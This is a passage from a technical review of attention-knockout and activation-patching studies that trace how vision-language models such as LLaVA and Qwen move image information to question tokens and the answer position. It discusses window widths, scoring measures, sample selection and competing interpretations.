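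Blocking attention in every layer at once doesn't show which layers the effect depends on. Testa and colleagues block all layers in a single run and then apply the logit lens at each depth, so a dip at layer 22 in their plots means that the effect is visible in the hidden states there. In a plot by Zhang and colleagues, the layer axis shows where attention was blocked, so the same dip means that blocking at layer 22 had an effect.

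In longer replies, blocking can also start partway through the answer. If it starts after 32 tokens, it doesn't affect a 20-token reply, so the average at that cutoff includes unaffected replies. Osaka and colleagues mark such cutoffs in their plots and base their conclusions on cutoffs that affect every reply.

### How precisely a window locates an effect

A 9-layer window centered on layer 4 covers layers 0 to 8, so a drop plotted at layer 4 may come from any of those nine layers or from several together. Zhang and colleagues report a second drop around layer 10, and a window centered there covers layers 6 to 14.

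Comparing neighboring windows helps a little in narrowing down which layers cause the drop. Moving the center from layer 4 to layer 5 removes layer 0 from the block and adds layer 9. If the drop then vanishes, layer 0 must have been part of the cause, unless blocking layer 9 offset the damage, which seems unlikely. Windows are also shorter at the ends of the model. One centered on layer 0 can cover only layers 0 to 4, so its effect isn't quite comparable with that of a full window.

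In the supplement to their paper, Zhang and colleagues also switch off whole attention or feed-forward steps. In those plots, the nine layers start at the plotted layer instead of being centered on it, so layer 4 stands for layers 4 to 12.

Window width also determines whether two separate effects look separate. The table shows which window centers would produce a drop if a model read the image only in layers 2 and 10.

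| Window width | Centers that cover layer 2 | Centers that cover layer 10 | What the plot shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1–3 | 9–11 | Two drops far apart |
| 7 | 0–5 | 7–13 | Two drops with one unaffected center between them |
| 9 | 0–6 | 6–14 | Two drops that touch |
| 15 | 0–9 | 3–17 | One broad drop, deepest where the window covers both layers |

Zhang and colleagues found this merging in LLaVA-1.5-13B when they repeated their experiment with windows of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 15 layers. They used questions such as whether a door is made of wood or metal. The order of events held at every width. Information passed from the image to the question tokens in two steps in lower layers, then from the question tokens to the answer position in middle layers. As the window widened, the two drops caused by blocking image-to-question attention gradually became one.

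The size of the drops was much less stable. Judging by the scales of the plots, blocking the answer position from attending to the question lowered the answer's probability by at most about 2% with one layer, 8% with five, 30% with the nine used in the main experiments, 50% with eleven and 60% with fifteen. For the path from image to question, the largest drop grew from about 20% with one layer to 50% with three and 70% with seven, then stayed near that level.

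If fifteen single-layer blocks each removed 2% of the probability independently, together they would remove about 26%. The actual figure is 60%, which fits the idea that a wide window blocks indirect routes that a narrow one leaves open. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that blocking more edges makes it harder for the model to process its input properly. Both explanations may be true, and varying the window width doesn't distinguish between them. It does show that a 30% drop in one study and an 8% drop in another may differ only because the first used a nine-layer window and the second a five-layer one.

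*Map the Flow* (2025), a study of video models, reports a similar test with windows of 1, 5, 9 and 13 layers. Information easily bypassed the one-layer block, while the three wider windows produced clear drops. In both studies, the choice among moderately wide windows affected the size of the result more than its overall pattern.

A window of fixed width also covers a larger share of the layers in a shallower model. Nine layers are 23% of the layers in LLaVA-1.5-13B but 28% of those in the 7-billion-parameter version. The safety-verdict study adjusts for this by setting the window to one eighth of the layers, which gives windows of 4, 6 and 8 layers in models with 28, 48 and 64. This makes models easier to compare, but a deeper model may not spread the same step over proportionally more layers.

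### Probability, accuracy and the logit gap

Zhang and colleagues report the relative change in the probability of the original answer, (p₂ − p₁) / p₁, as a percentage. If knockout lowers the probability of "right" from 0.80 to 0.56, the change is −30%. All other tokens together have a probability of 0.44, so the model still answers "right" and accuracy doesn't change. The measure picks up effects that are too weak to change an answer, which a reader may easily mistake for failures.

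The measure also follows one exact token. Many tokenizers treat "Right" and "right" as different tokens, so a block that only changed the answer's capitalization would register as a large drop. When an answer is split into several tokens, the researcher has to choose which one to follow. Zhang and colleagues used the first token of the answer word in their main experiments and got similar results with the last.

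The safety-verdict study compares two inputs that have opposite correct answers. For the bedroom, the second input could be a mirror image of the photo, for which "left" is correct. Let z be the score of "right" minus the score of "left" before the softmax, which is a difference in logits. The gap is z for the photo minus z for its mirror image, and the measure is the fraction of it that remains under the block:

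remaining fraction = (z̃_photo − z̃_mirror) / (z_photo − z_mirror)

The tilde marks values measured with attention blocked. In the next table, the probabilities of "right" and "left" sum to 1, and mirroring the photo swaps them.

| Probability of the correct answer | Relative change | Does the answer change? | Remaining fraction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 → 0.56 | −30% | No | 17% |
| 0.999 → 0.95 | −5% | No | 43% |
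| 0.52 → 0.48 | −8% | Yes | −100% |

In the second row, more than half of the gap is gone, but a plot of probabilities would show almost no effect, because probabilities near 1 barely move even when the underlying scores change a lot. In the third row, a tiny shift changes the answer. The remaining fraction makes this shift look large because it divides by the original gap, which was close to zero. The measure is unreliable when that gap is very small.

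A block can also change accuracy without changing the gap. Suppose z is 1 for the photo and −1 for the mirror image, and the model answers both correctly. If a block adds 1.5 to both values, they become 2.5 and 0.5. The gap is still 2, so the remaining fraction is 100%, but the model now answers "right" both times and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Whether this counts as a null result depends on what the experiment is testing. The visual difference between the photos still affects z as much as before, but the block has added a bias toward "right" that makes one answer wrong.

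Accuracy can also miss the effects of a knockout, because changes in opposite directions cancel. When Testa and colleagues blocked the instruction from the video, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its choice on 8.19% of the 1,600 spatial items, but accuracy rose by only 0.06 points. That works out to 131 changed choices, of which 66 became correct and 65 became wrong. The changes might be mere noise on items where the model had hardly any preference, but readers can consider that possibility only if a study reports more than accuracy.

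How a study reads out the answer also matters. Testa and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two full sentences instead of asking the model for the letter A or B, because this let them examine single words. On items about the order of events, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 77% with letters and 43% with sentences, before any knockout. This may be partly because the model assigns some time words a higher probability than others regardless of the video. Without the video, it chose correctly in 82% of cases when the true description used "before" and in 42% when it used "after".

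*Pathways* reports an extreme disagreement between two measures in an activation patching test. The model was given noise instead of an image, along with text states copied from a run with the real image, and had to say where a shape was. Accuracy was 100%, but the restoration score was only 0.08. In 399 of 400 cases the model's top answer was "center", which wasn't one of the four permitted answers. Accuracy was 100% because it compared only those four, and the correct one always ranked highest among them. The restoration score was low because it used the probability over the whole vocabulary, most of which had gone to "center". Researchers running knockout experiments must also choose between ranking a few answers and using the full distribution.

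### Scoring free descriptions

None of these measures works well for a paragraph of text, because a model can describe the same scene in many ways. Kaduri and colleagues had a language model list the objects in the original description and in the one written under a knockout, then match the lists. Precision is the share of objects in the new description that also appear in the original, and recall is the share of the original objects that survive. The F1 score combines them:

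F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one photo, pigeons gather around a bagel and a plastic spoon. When the generated words could not attend to the image, the model mentioned a pigeon but no bagel or spoon, giving a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5. The model also wrote that the pigeon was defecating from a ledge. This invented event does not affect the score, which counts only objects.

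The judge is also somewhat inconsistent. For a photo of a cat in a sink, it found six objects in the original description in one comparison and seven in another. Even when a knockout hardly changes the description, the average F1 is only about 0.8, so a score of 0.4 is about half the practical maximum. Human raters made similar errors. People and the judge agreed 95% of the time on the simpler question of whether an object appears in a description.

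### Which questions to include

GQA's questions are sorted into 15 groups by form and subject, and Zhang and colleagues used six. They first dropped the four groups of simple yes/no checks, then kept the groups on which LLaVA-1.5-13B was more than 80% accurate, except one with only 556 questions. This left four groups. For variety, they added easier subtypes from two groups on which the model was 71% accurate, such as questions about where in the picture an object is. Finally, they kept only questions the model answered correctly, at most 1,000 per group and 5,525 in total.

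It makes sense to keep only correct answers because the relative change tracks the probability of whichever answer the model originally gave. If that answer was wrong, a drop in its probability may be an improvement, and averaging it with drops on correct answers would be meaningless. Correct answers also tend to start with higher probabilities, which leaves more room for a drop.

But this filter makes harm easier to find than benefit. If Testa and colleagues had kept only the spatial items that the model got right, about 67% of the 1,600, they would have seen the 65 answers that became wrong and none of the 66 that became right. They would have found a drop in accuracy of about 6 points instead of no change.

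The filter also fails to remove lucky guesses. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that process video with sound, also uses only correct answers. Its main model scored 42% on the full benchmark, which has four options per question. If the model answers some questions reliably and picks at random on the rest, it answers about 23% reliably and gets another 19% right by chance. Nearly half of the correct answers would then be guesses, which need not depend on any path from the video. The real share is probably lower, since models can often rule out an option or two, but it could still dilute the measured effects considerably. By the same calculation, guesses make up about 15% of the correct answers to GQA's two-option questions about spatial relations, where LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 87%.

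The sample excludes the hard questions. LLaVA-1.5-13B correctly answered only 53% of GQA's open questions about relations and 56% of those about the whole scene, and neither group is included. The model might process these questions along the same paths as the sampled ones and fail at the end, or the visual information might never reach the question tokens. A sample of correct answers can't distinguish these explanations. It supports claims only about how the model reaches correct answers, mostly on fairly easy questions.

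An average can hide different behaviors within a sample. A mean drop of 60% could come from every answer losing 60% of its probability, or from six in ten answers losing all of it and the rest losing none. In the data of Testa and colleagues, the average for questions about the order of events drifted toward the wrong description in late layers. When they separated correct from incorrect answers, they found that the incorrect ones accounted for most of this drift.

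Small differences are hard to interpret when the sample is small. Neo and colleagues ran their knockouts on 100 hand-picked questions, so one question is worth about a percentage point. The difference between 67% and 68% in their two widest regions is therefore meaningless, though a difference of 15 points is probably meaningful. Osaka and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the images and recalculating the loss. They caution that the resulting intervals don't cover variation between runs, which can matter for long answers.

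To make a knockout result interpretable, a study should report:

- the exact source and target tokens, and whether special tokens stay open
- the blocked layers, the depth of the model and, for a window, which of its layers the plot shows
- results for at least one narrower and one wider window
- the measure, the permitted answers and a second measure of a different kind
- how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right
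- how the sample was chosen, the accuracy before selection, and results by question type
- the number of questions and an estimate of the uncertainty

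## From the image to the question

The text-mediated route begins when question tokens draw information from image tokens. To find the layers where this happens, Zhang and colleagues blocked attention from all question tokens to all image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-13B, using a sliding window of nine layers.

### An early drop and a later one

The probability of the answer fell by about 60% on average across the six groups of questions when the window was centered on layers 0 to 4. A second drop, around layer 10, averaged about 21% in four of the groups and was smaller in the other two. If the model normally gives "right" a probability of 0.80 for the bedroom photo, a 60% drop would leave 0.32 and a 21% drop would leave 0.63.

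The questions in the four groups with the clearer later drop are about an object's material or similar properties, which of two objects fits a description, or positions. Those in the other two groups are about what two objects have in common, or whether something is in the picture ("Are there either women or men that are running?"). Perhaps answering these depends less on details from one place in the image. For example, "color" is a fair guess for what a bike and a dog have in common, even without a close look.

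In the supplement, Zhang and colleagues blocked parts of the question separately. The early drop appeared whichever part they blocked, but the later one depended on the words. When the model had to choose between wood and metal, the later drop was much larger if they blocked the correct option from attending to the image than if they blocked the wrong one. The token "wood" seems to collect the visual evidence for "wood". In questions like the one about the door and the bed, blocking the options mattered less, and most of the effect came from blocking the object names and the rest of the sentence. This may be because "right" and "left" come before "bed", so the causal mask prevents their hidden states from containing anything about the second object.

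They also checked whether the block changes the question tokens. They decoded ten words from each question token's final state, with and without the block, and measured the overlap between the two sets. The overlap fell most when they applied the block in the lower layers. The text-mediated route requires such a change, but a block that merely disturbed the model would also cause one.

### Objects and background

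To see which parts of the image matter at each depth, Zhang and colleagues repeated the knockout separately for the patches that show an object from the question and for all other patches. Blocking the question's attention to the other patches accounted for most of the early drop, and blocking its attention to the object patches accounted for most of the later one. The drops occurred at similar layers for all six groups of questions.

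Attention knockout experiments suggest that the model combines the image and the question in two stages. The question tokens take up information about the whole scene in a general stage, and details of the objects that the question mentions in a question-specific stage.

Attention weights in other work fit this order. *Revealing Perception and Generation Dynamics in LVLMs* (2025) describes attention covering nearly the entire image in the first two layers and later narrowing to the relevant object, an apple in its example. *Back to the Question* tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with one relevant image and up to five distracting ones. Beyond the earlier layers, question tokens gave the relevant image more than an equal share of their attention to images, although the distractors together still received most of it.

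The split shows where the important patches lie at each depth, but neither it nor the attention weights show what the question tokens take from the image. The idea that the early layers transfer a general impression of the scene is a further inference, and the result may have a simpler explanation. The other patches often far outnumber the object patches, so if early attention is spread over the whole image, they also receive most of it. Blocking them would then disturb the early layers more, whatever the patches contain. Zhang and colleagues report no control that blocks an equal number of random patches, or patches that receive an equal amount of attention.

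### Other models and harder questions

The two-stage pattern is not peculiar to one model. Zhang and colleagues ran the same experiments on three more:

| Model | What differs from LLaVA-1.5-13B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 layers instead of 40 | Two drops, but the early one is considerably smaller |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | 32 layers; splits the image into a grid and encodes each part separately | Two drops |
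| Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 32 layers; the same image splitting, with a different language model | One visible drop; other patches matter first, then object patches |

The last row supports the two-stage account less directly. Blocking all attention from the image to the question shows no sign of two stages, and their order appears only after the split into patches. The early drop in LLaVA-1.5-7B is weak, and it comes mainly from the other patches, which are supposed to carry the general information. Either the smaller model relies less on a general stage, or the size of the drop reflects something else. The four models share an image encoder and similar training data, so they are not independent tests.

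The pattern also appeared on OK-VQA and A-OKVQA, two collections of questions that require outside knowledge as well as the image.

Image encoders sometimes produce a few patch vectors with very large norms, which earlier research found to hold global information instead of local detail. These vectors, rather than the background as such, could have caused the early drop. To test this, Zhang and colleagues excluded patches with a norm above 57, on average 3.3 of the 576 in each image, and the results stayed the same.

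This doesn't rule out attention sinks inside the language model, because they are different tokens. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the language model makes little use of the encoder's high-norm tokens. The language model's own image sinks have other origins, and their input vectors are nearly identical across images (similarity above 0.95). These sinks can pass very little information about a particular photo to the question tokens, but excluding high-norm patches would leave most of them in place.

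### Visual information or spare attention?

*VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains the early drop without any transfer of visual information. Its sink reading is that question tokens in the shallow layers attend to image tokens but get nothing useful from them, so blocking does harm because the attention has to go elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues, who favor the transfer reading, attribute the harm to question tokens missing information about the scene.

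Fan and colleagues compared knockout with what they call attention merging, which adds up the attention that a text token gives to all image tokens and puts the total on one of them. In the earlier example with five tokens, merging would put a weight of 0.68 on one image token and leave the other weights at 0.18, 0.07 and 0.07. Knockout would raise the other three to 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Merging removes the content of 575 patches without raising the weights on the text.

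They ran the comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers 61.95% of GQA questions correctly when intact. They count layers from 1, so their layer 1 is layer 0 in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

| Layers changed | Accuracy with image attention blocked | Accuracy with image attention merged |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 57.41% | 61.98% |
| 1–7 | 57.18% | 61.51% |
| 9–15 | 51.73% | 49.42% |

In the first two layers, blocking lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, while merging did not lower it. The choice of token made little difference, with four different tokens giving accuracies between 61.55% and 61.98%. But in layers 9 to 15, merging lowered accuracy even more than blocking did, so the model needs the content of the patches there. Blocking the most-attended tenth of the image tokens in these layers lowered accuracy to 54.09%, while blocking the least-attended tenth left it at 61.93%. These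 results fit well with a question-specific stage.

In further tests, Fan and colleagues traced most of the early damage to the first layer. The intact LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B models averaged 72.6 across four benchmarks. Blocking the image in the first layer alone lowered this average to 65.2, but blocking it in layers 2 to 7 lowered it only to 72.1. Removing either half of the image tokens early on lowered the average by at most 0.2 points, so neither half was essential.

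The first layer may also explain why the early drop appears where it does. A nine-layer window includes layer 0 only when it is centered at layer 4 or below, and these windows produced the sharp drop in the study by Zhang and colleagues. If blocking layer 0 caused the whole drop, the drop would appear in the same place even if layers 1 to 8 transferred nothing.

The first layer may be unusually fragile. In later layers, a sink in the system prompt can absorb the freed attention. When Fan and colleagues removed the image sinks in one example, the text sinks gained 0.051 of the 0.053 attention weight that the image sinks had held. But sinks seem to need a few layers to form. Kang and colleagues found that the very large activations typical of sink tokens emerge in the early layers, and *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reports that image tokens begin to behave like sinks after layer 2.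 In the first layer there may be no sink to take the freed attention, so more of it would go to ordinary text. The image tokens would not be sinks there either, but would just hold a large amount of attention that other tokens do not normally receive.

### What the merging test leaves open

Some of the evidence for the sink reading fits the transfer reading equally well. Fan and colleagues point out that in shallow layers the same image regions receive the most attention whatever the question is. A general stage would produce the same pattern, since it is supposed to collect information about the scene before the model focuses on the details relevant to the question.

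Merging also leaves one image token readable. Because the image encoder mixes patches, even a patch of wall may contain a rough summary of the bedroom. The general stage would transfer this kind of summary, and merging does not remove it. Another reason for caution is an appendix table that lists 61.5% on GQA for blocking layers 1 to 7. The main results give that figure for merging and 57.18% for blocking, so the row probably shows a merged run. In the same row, the perception score on the MME benchmark falls from 1,507.6 to 1,411.2. If the row does show merging, removing the early content lowered that score.

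The largest gap is in the choice of model. The merging results come from LLaVA-1.5-7B, where Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller early drop than in the 13-billion-parameter version. They also measured the probability of correct answers, which can fall a lot without changing accuracy. The evidence from the larger model is indirect. VisiPruner, the pruning method the paper is named after, merges image attention in the first layer, blocks it in the other shallow layers and later keeps only a few image tokens. With this method, LLaVA-1.5-13B lost 2.0 points on GQA and InternVL2.5-8B lost 4.8, so the LLaVA model can evidently work without most image attention in the early layers.

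Two of Zhang and colleagues' results don't fit easily with the sink interpretation. Blocking the background patches caused most of the early drop, even though the object patches were left unblocked and could still receive some attention. On the questions about wood or metal, blocking wider windows of layers caused larger drops, which damage from the first layer alone would not explain. This pattern would appear if the question tokens can pick up information in any of several layers, but also if a disturbance builds up from layer to layer.

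### Removing the early layers from the comparison

If the early layers transfer something essential, a model should do worse when the image tokens skip them. In *DeepInsert*, Choraria, Wu and colleagues (2025) retrained LLaVA-1.5 so that the image tokens joined the text only at a later layer. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Layer at which the image enters | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
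|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal design) | 58.2 | 60.5 |
| 4 | 58.3 | 60.5 |
| 8 | 56.9 | 59.6 |

Having the image tokens skip the first four layers made no difference. This shows that LLaVA does not need to read the image in those layers, but the original model may still do so, because retraining could have moved a general stage to later layers. The result does count against the idea that the first layer always needs image tokens as a place for spare attention, since a model trained without them there learns to work without them.

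Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) avoided retraining in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*. They compared an ordinary image-to-text knockout with a stronger intervention called layer skipping, which also copies the image tokens past the chosen layers unchanged. They tested both on six benchmarks, with 2,000 questions each, and scaled the scores so that the intact model scored 1 and the model without any image scored 0.

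Skipping the first six layers left LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and InternVL2-8B with scores above 0.9. With a sliding window of five layers, performance suffered most near layer 8 in LLaVA, layer 16 in OneVision and layer 12 in InternVL2, while windows at the start had little effect. This agrees with the weak early drop in the smaller LLaVA model. It is also consistent with the loss of 4.5 points on GQA, because a score above 0.9 allows a loss of a few points.

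The comparison also separates processing the image from passing its information to the text. In OneVision, blocking the text tokens from attending to the image in layers 6 to 12 did no harm, but making the image tokens skip those layers did a lot. The model was still processing the image at the image positions in those layers, and the result did not have to reach the text until later. In LLaVA, the curves for the two interventions fell together.

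A cleaner test of the early drop would repeat the merging experiment on LLaVA-1.5-13B, using Zhang and colleagues' questions and probability measure, and put all the attention on a token from an unrelated photo. Under the sink reading, this should cause almost no loss, whereas under the transfer reading the loss should be close to that of a knockout, because the remaining token contains no information about the right scene.

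Another approach is to copy hidden states from one run of a model into another instead of blocking attention edges. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) did this at text positions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its measure is positive when states from a matching run help the model recover the correct answer. In the earliest layers tested, the text states had no positive effect, but by layer 24 their effect had reached 0.364 in one set of items. The effect of copying the image states fell from 0.960 at layer 0 to 0.374 at layer 24. Usable visual evidence therefore reached the text positions between the early layers and layer 24. The model and the task differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, so this does not settle what happens in LLaVA. For now, the evidence is much better for a question-specific stage than for a general one.

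### Blocking only the object

The evidence for the question-specific stage comes mostly from short answers about GQA photos. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* tests more directly where models extract information about an object. It studies both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and the newer InternVL3.5-8B on 2,248 objects in 1,720 photos. The models had to list the objects in a photo or give the coordinates of a box around one.

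A model could report a bed just because the photo shows a bedroom. To exclude such guesses from context, the researchers made a second version of each photo with the object removed and the background filled in. They kept only cases in which each model detected the object in the original but not in the altered photo.

They first confirmed that the object patches hold the necessary information by replacing them at the input with an average image vector. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, where these patches made up 8% of the image, the score for drawing boxes fell from 35.3% to 5.9%, and the score for naming objects fell from 58.1% to 19.4%. When they replaced the same number of random patches instead, the scores were 35.1% and 56.6%. In InternVL3.5, replacing the object patches lowered the box score from 72.6% to 11.3% and the naming score from 83.3% to 33.2%.

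The knockout then blocked every token after the image from reading the object patches in a group of four layers. InternVL3.5's performance fell most when the blocked layers were in the middle to later part of the model, while the LLaVA models' performance fell most with early to middle layers blocked. Palacios and colleagues also found a later peak in InternVL2 than in LLaVA, so LLaVA's "around layer 10" can't be assumed to hold for other models.

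The models differ in too many ways to say why. InternVL3.5 has a different language model and image encoder, merges every four neighboring patches into one token, and receives each photo both as a small overview and as detailed crops. Removing the object from the crops lowered the box score by 9.7 points and removing it from the overview lowered it by 36.4, but removing it from both lowered it by 61.4. A knockout that blocked only the crops or only the overview would therefore badly underestimate how much the model depends on the object.

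### From layers to attention heads

A knockout of four whole layers covers more than a hundred attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B. To find out which heads matter, the same researchers switched to activation patching. They ran the model on the altered photo, copied in the output of one head from a run on the original, and calculated how much of the lost performance came back:

mediation fraction = (P_altered − P_patched) / (P_altered − P_original)

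P is the perplexity of the correct answer, which is lower when the model assigns that answer a higher probability. The fraction is 1 if patching the one head fully reverses the rise in perplexity and 0 if it reverses none of it. For example, if removing the bed raises the perplexity from 2 to 6 and patching a head lowers it to 5, the fraction is 1/4.

Across 50 photos, most heads scored close to zero. The few with clear effects were mainly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and layers 16 to 22 of InternVL3.5, roughly where the knockouts had impaired performance. This agreement is valuable because patching restores information from a run in which the object was present, so it tests the information carried as well as the attention edges. However, the patching covered all the prompt tokens together, so it cannot separate effects at the question tokens from effects at the answer position.

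Naming an object and drawing a box around it relied on partly different heads. The ten strongest heads for each task had two in common in LLaVA and one in InternVL3.5. Yet switching off the naming heads also made the boxes much worse. The researchers take this to mean that the model first identifies an object and then locates it. The result is convincing evidence that drawing the box depends on the naming heads, but it is less convincing about the order, because both tasks could draw on the same early information at the same time.

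### Does a spatial answer need an exact location?

A model might answer the question about the door and the bed by finding both objects and comparing their positions. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with similar methods on 614 photos from a benchmark of simple object pairs. The models had to draw a box around each object and, separately, choose the spatial relation between them from four options.

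Only one of the three models was good at both tasks. LLaVA-1.5-7B chose the right relation in 24.8% of cases, which is chance level, so a block that leaves this score unchanged is uninformative. The 13-billion-parameter version reached 40.2%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 96.1%. The table shows how replacing the patches of one object with an average image vector affected Qwen. The target is the object whose position the question asks about, and the reference is the object it is compared with.

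| Patches replaced | Box around target | Box around reference | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 86.6% | 96.1% |
| Target | 19.6% | 86.3% | 94.8% |
| Target and one ring around it | 2.6% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Reference | 84.3% | 25.6% | 95.8% |
| Reference and one ring around it | 83.3% | 4.3% | 92.8% |

Qwen could no longer draw a box around the target in most cases, but it still named the relation almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues conclude that a spatial answer needs a rough layout of the objects but not their exact boundaries.

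When attention knockout stopped all later tokens from attending to the object patches in every layer, relation accuracy fell strongly in Qwen and toward chance in LLaVA-1.5-13B. Blocking attention to random patches instead reduced accuracy less. So the models can still identify the relation when the content of an object's patches is removed, but they do much worse when later tokens can't attend to those patches.

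There are at least two ways to reconcile these findings. First, a region of average vectors still marks where the object was, and a knockout hides that mark. Second, the replacement experiments removed only one object at a time. If the bed is at the far left of the photo, the door is probably to its right, so the model could guess the answer without any information about the door. The knockout appears to have covered both objects, which would remove this clue. Replacing both objects at once, or blocking just one, would make the experiments easier to compare.

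Blocking four layers at a time showed in which layers each task depends on the objects. Drawing boxes depended most on layers 16 to 19 in LLaVA-1.5-13B and layers 16 to 23 in Qwen. The relations task in Qwen depended on several groups of early and middle layers, and no single group was critical. In the patching experiments, the two tasks again shared few heads: two or three of the ten strongest and three to seven of the fifty strongest.

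The overlap among the top fifty heads is close to chance, since two random sets of fifty from LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads would share between two and three on average. In the same model, naming objects and drawing boxes shared twenty of their top fifty heads, so those tasks appear much more closely related than drawing boxes and judging relations. Still, switching off the heads for drawing boxes strongly reduced accuracy on relations, which suggests that the few shared heads, or later computations that depend on them, matter a great deal.

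## From the question and the image to the answer position

Two early knockout studies of LLaVA reached different conclusions about whether visual information reaches the answer position through the text or directly from the image. Zhang and colleagues found that blocking attention from the answer position to the image hardly changes the answer. Neo and colleagues found that blocking attention from the answer position to a small part of the image makes the model fail on up to a third of simple questions.

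### Blocking the question, the image and the position itself

Zhang and colleagues stopped the answer position of LLaVA-1.5-13B from reading the question tokens, the image tokens or itself, using nine-layer windows.

Blocking attention from the answer position to the question lowered the answer's probability in all six groups of questions, mainly in the middle layers. When the model had to say whether a door was wood or metal, the probability fell by up to about 30%. Blocking attention to the image had almost no effect, except for a slight drop on questions about where an object is ("In which part of the image is the dog?"). On the wood-or-metal questions, blocking the image made no clear difference at any window width from 1 to 15 layers.

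Blocking the position from attending to itself also changed almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the input at this position holds nothing crucial for the answer. The test can't fully establish this, because the block leaves whatever the position already holds in its hidden state.

The 30% drop alone doesn't prove that visual information travels along this path, but a finer test provides more evidence. Blocking the answer position from the correct option ("wood") lowered the answer's probability, while blocking it from the wrong option ("metal") raised it. Blocking it from the rest of the question had much less effect. The answer position may only need access to "wood" in order to copy it, but visual information also seems to gather at "wood", as the previous section reported. Information from the rest of the question also reaches the options in lower layers, before information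 from the options reaches the answer position.

By contrast, blocking the correct option had little effect for the question about the door and the bed, probably again because the options come before "bed".

### When the answer becomes readable

Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the answer position after every layer to see when the model forms its answer. They tracked the lowercase and capitalized tokens for each answer, such as "right" and "Right". Around the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-13B, the probability of the lowercase token rose sharply from near zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the group of questions. It then fell back almost to zero, and the capitalized token replaced the lowercase one after about layer 20.

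The model seems to find the answer first and adjust its written form later. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a semantic step followed by a syntactic one, but capitalization alone is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B showed no lowercase stage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the line break it puts before its answer may already prompt a capital letter.

The timing fits the text-mediated route, since the lowercase answer appears while information is moving from the question to the answer position, just after it has moved from the image to the question tokens. If the model no longer needs the image by then, removing it should not reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues removed the image tokens from the last 20 of LLaVA-v1.6-13B's 40 layers. Accuracy stayed the same on six sets of questions, and inference took about 40% less time. This is a stricter test than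 blocking only the answer position's attention to the image, because no token can attend to the image in those layers.

### A caption in place of the image

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the image with dense captions, which describe many small regions of a photo. They gave these captions to Vicuna-1.5-13B, the text-only model that LLaVA-1.5-13B builds on, and tested two groups of questions. The answer position again took information from the question in the middle layers. But it also took information directly from the captions in lower layers, where LLaVA's answer position had taken almost none from the image.

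They take this to mean that captions and questions go through separate stages of processing. The difference from images may have a simpler explanation. A caption can contain "wooden door" in words the model can use at once, while LLaVA's image tokens don't correspond to words when they enter the model. The comparison also changes both the input and the weights, because LLaVA's training altered Vicuna's weights. Giving the same captions to LLaVA would show which change matters.

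### Naming an object in the picture

Neo and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to identify objects in 100 hand-picked images. The questions, such as "What is on the bench?", did not name the object, and the answers were words like "book", "dog" and "cup".

They also wrote the start of the model's reply, "It is a", so that the next token had to be the object's name. Without this prefilled text, the reply might begin with "A" or "The", which would not identify the object. The prefill also moves the answer position from the end of the template to the word "a". The words "It" and "is" now come between the question and the answer position, and they can attend to the image and pass information on even when the last position's own attention to the image is blocked.

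The table shows the share of performance that remained when the answer position could not attend to the object's patches and one ring of patches around them, and when it could not attend to the rest of the image.

| Layers blocked | Object and one ring blocked | Rest of the image blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 5–14 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 11–20 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 15–24 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 21–31 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
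| All | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Neo and colleagues conclude that the model processes the wider scene in early layers and extracts the object directly in middle to late layers. The 18% loss in layers 15 to 24 is modest but probably real, since the margin of error with 100 questions is about 8 percentage points. In LLaVA-Phi-3, a related model, blocking the object also did the most harm in middle to late layers.

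Reading from the image tokens in late layers might be useful because some of them decode to the name of the object they show. Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the patches of large objects in 170 photos. In the best layer for each photo, on average about three quarters of the way through the model, 23.7% of these patches decoded to the object's name. A position that has to produce "book" could then get something close to that word from the book's patches.

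Even here, information can also reach the answer position indirectly. When Neo and colleagues replaced the object's patches and one ring around them with an average vector at the input, 87% of the answers became wrong. Blocking attention from the answer position to the same patches in every layer caused a drop of only 33%. If both figures are percentages of answers, at least 54% of the answers depended on these patches but stayed correct without direct attention to them. The information could have come through the question tokens, through "It is", or through image tokens outside the ring. Neo and colleagues didn't knock out the question tokens, so their results don't show how much each route contributed.

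### Which differences could explain the conflict

The two experiments differ in almost every choice an experimenter can make.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Neo and colleagues | Could this explain the conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaVA-1.5-13B, plus three others | LLaVA-1.5-7B, plus LLaVA-Phi-3 | Unlikely |
| Task | Choices, comparisons, positions, yes/no | Naming an object | Yes |
| Correct answer appears in the question | In three of six groups | No | Yes |
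| Answer position | End of the template | After "It is a" | Yes |
| Image tokens blocked | All of them | The object and its surroundings, or the rest | Only if the remaining patches mislead the model |
| Layers blocked | 9 of 40 | 10 or 11 of 32, or all | In part |
| Measure | Probability of the original answer | Share of performance left | Unlikely |
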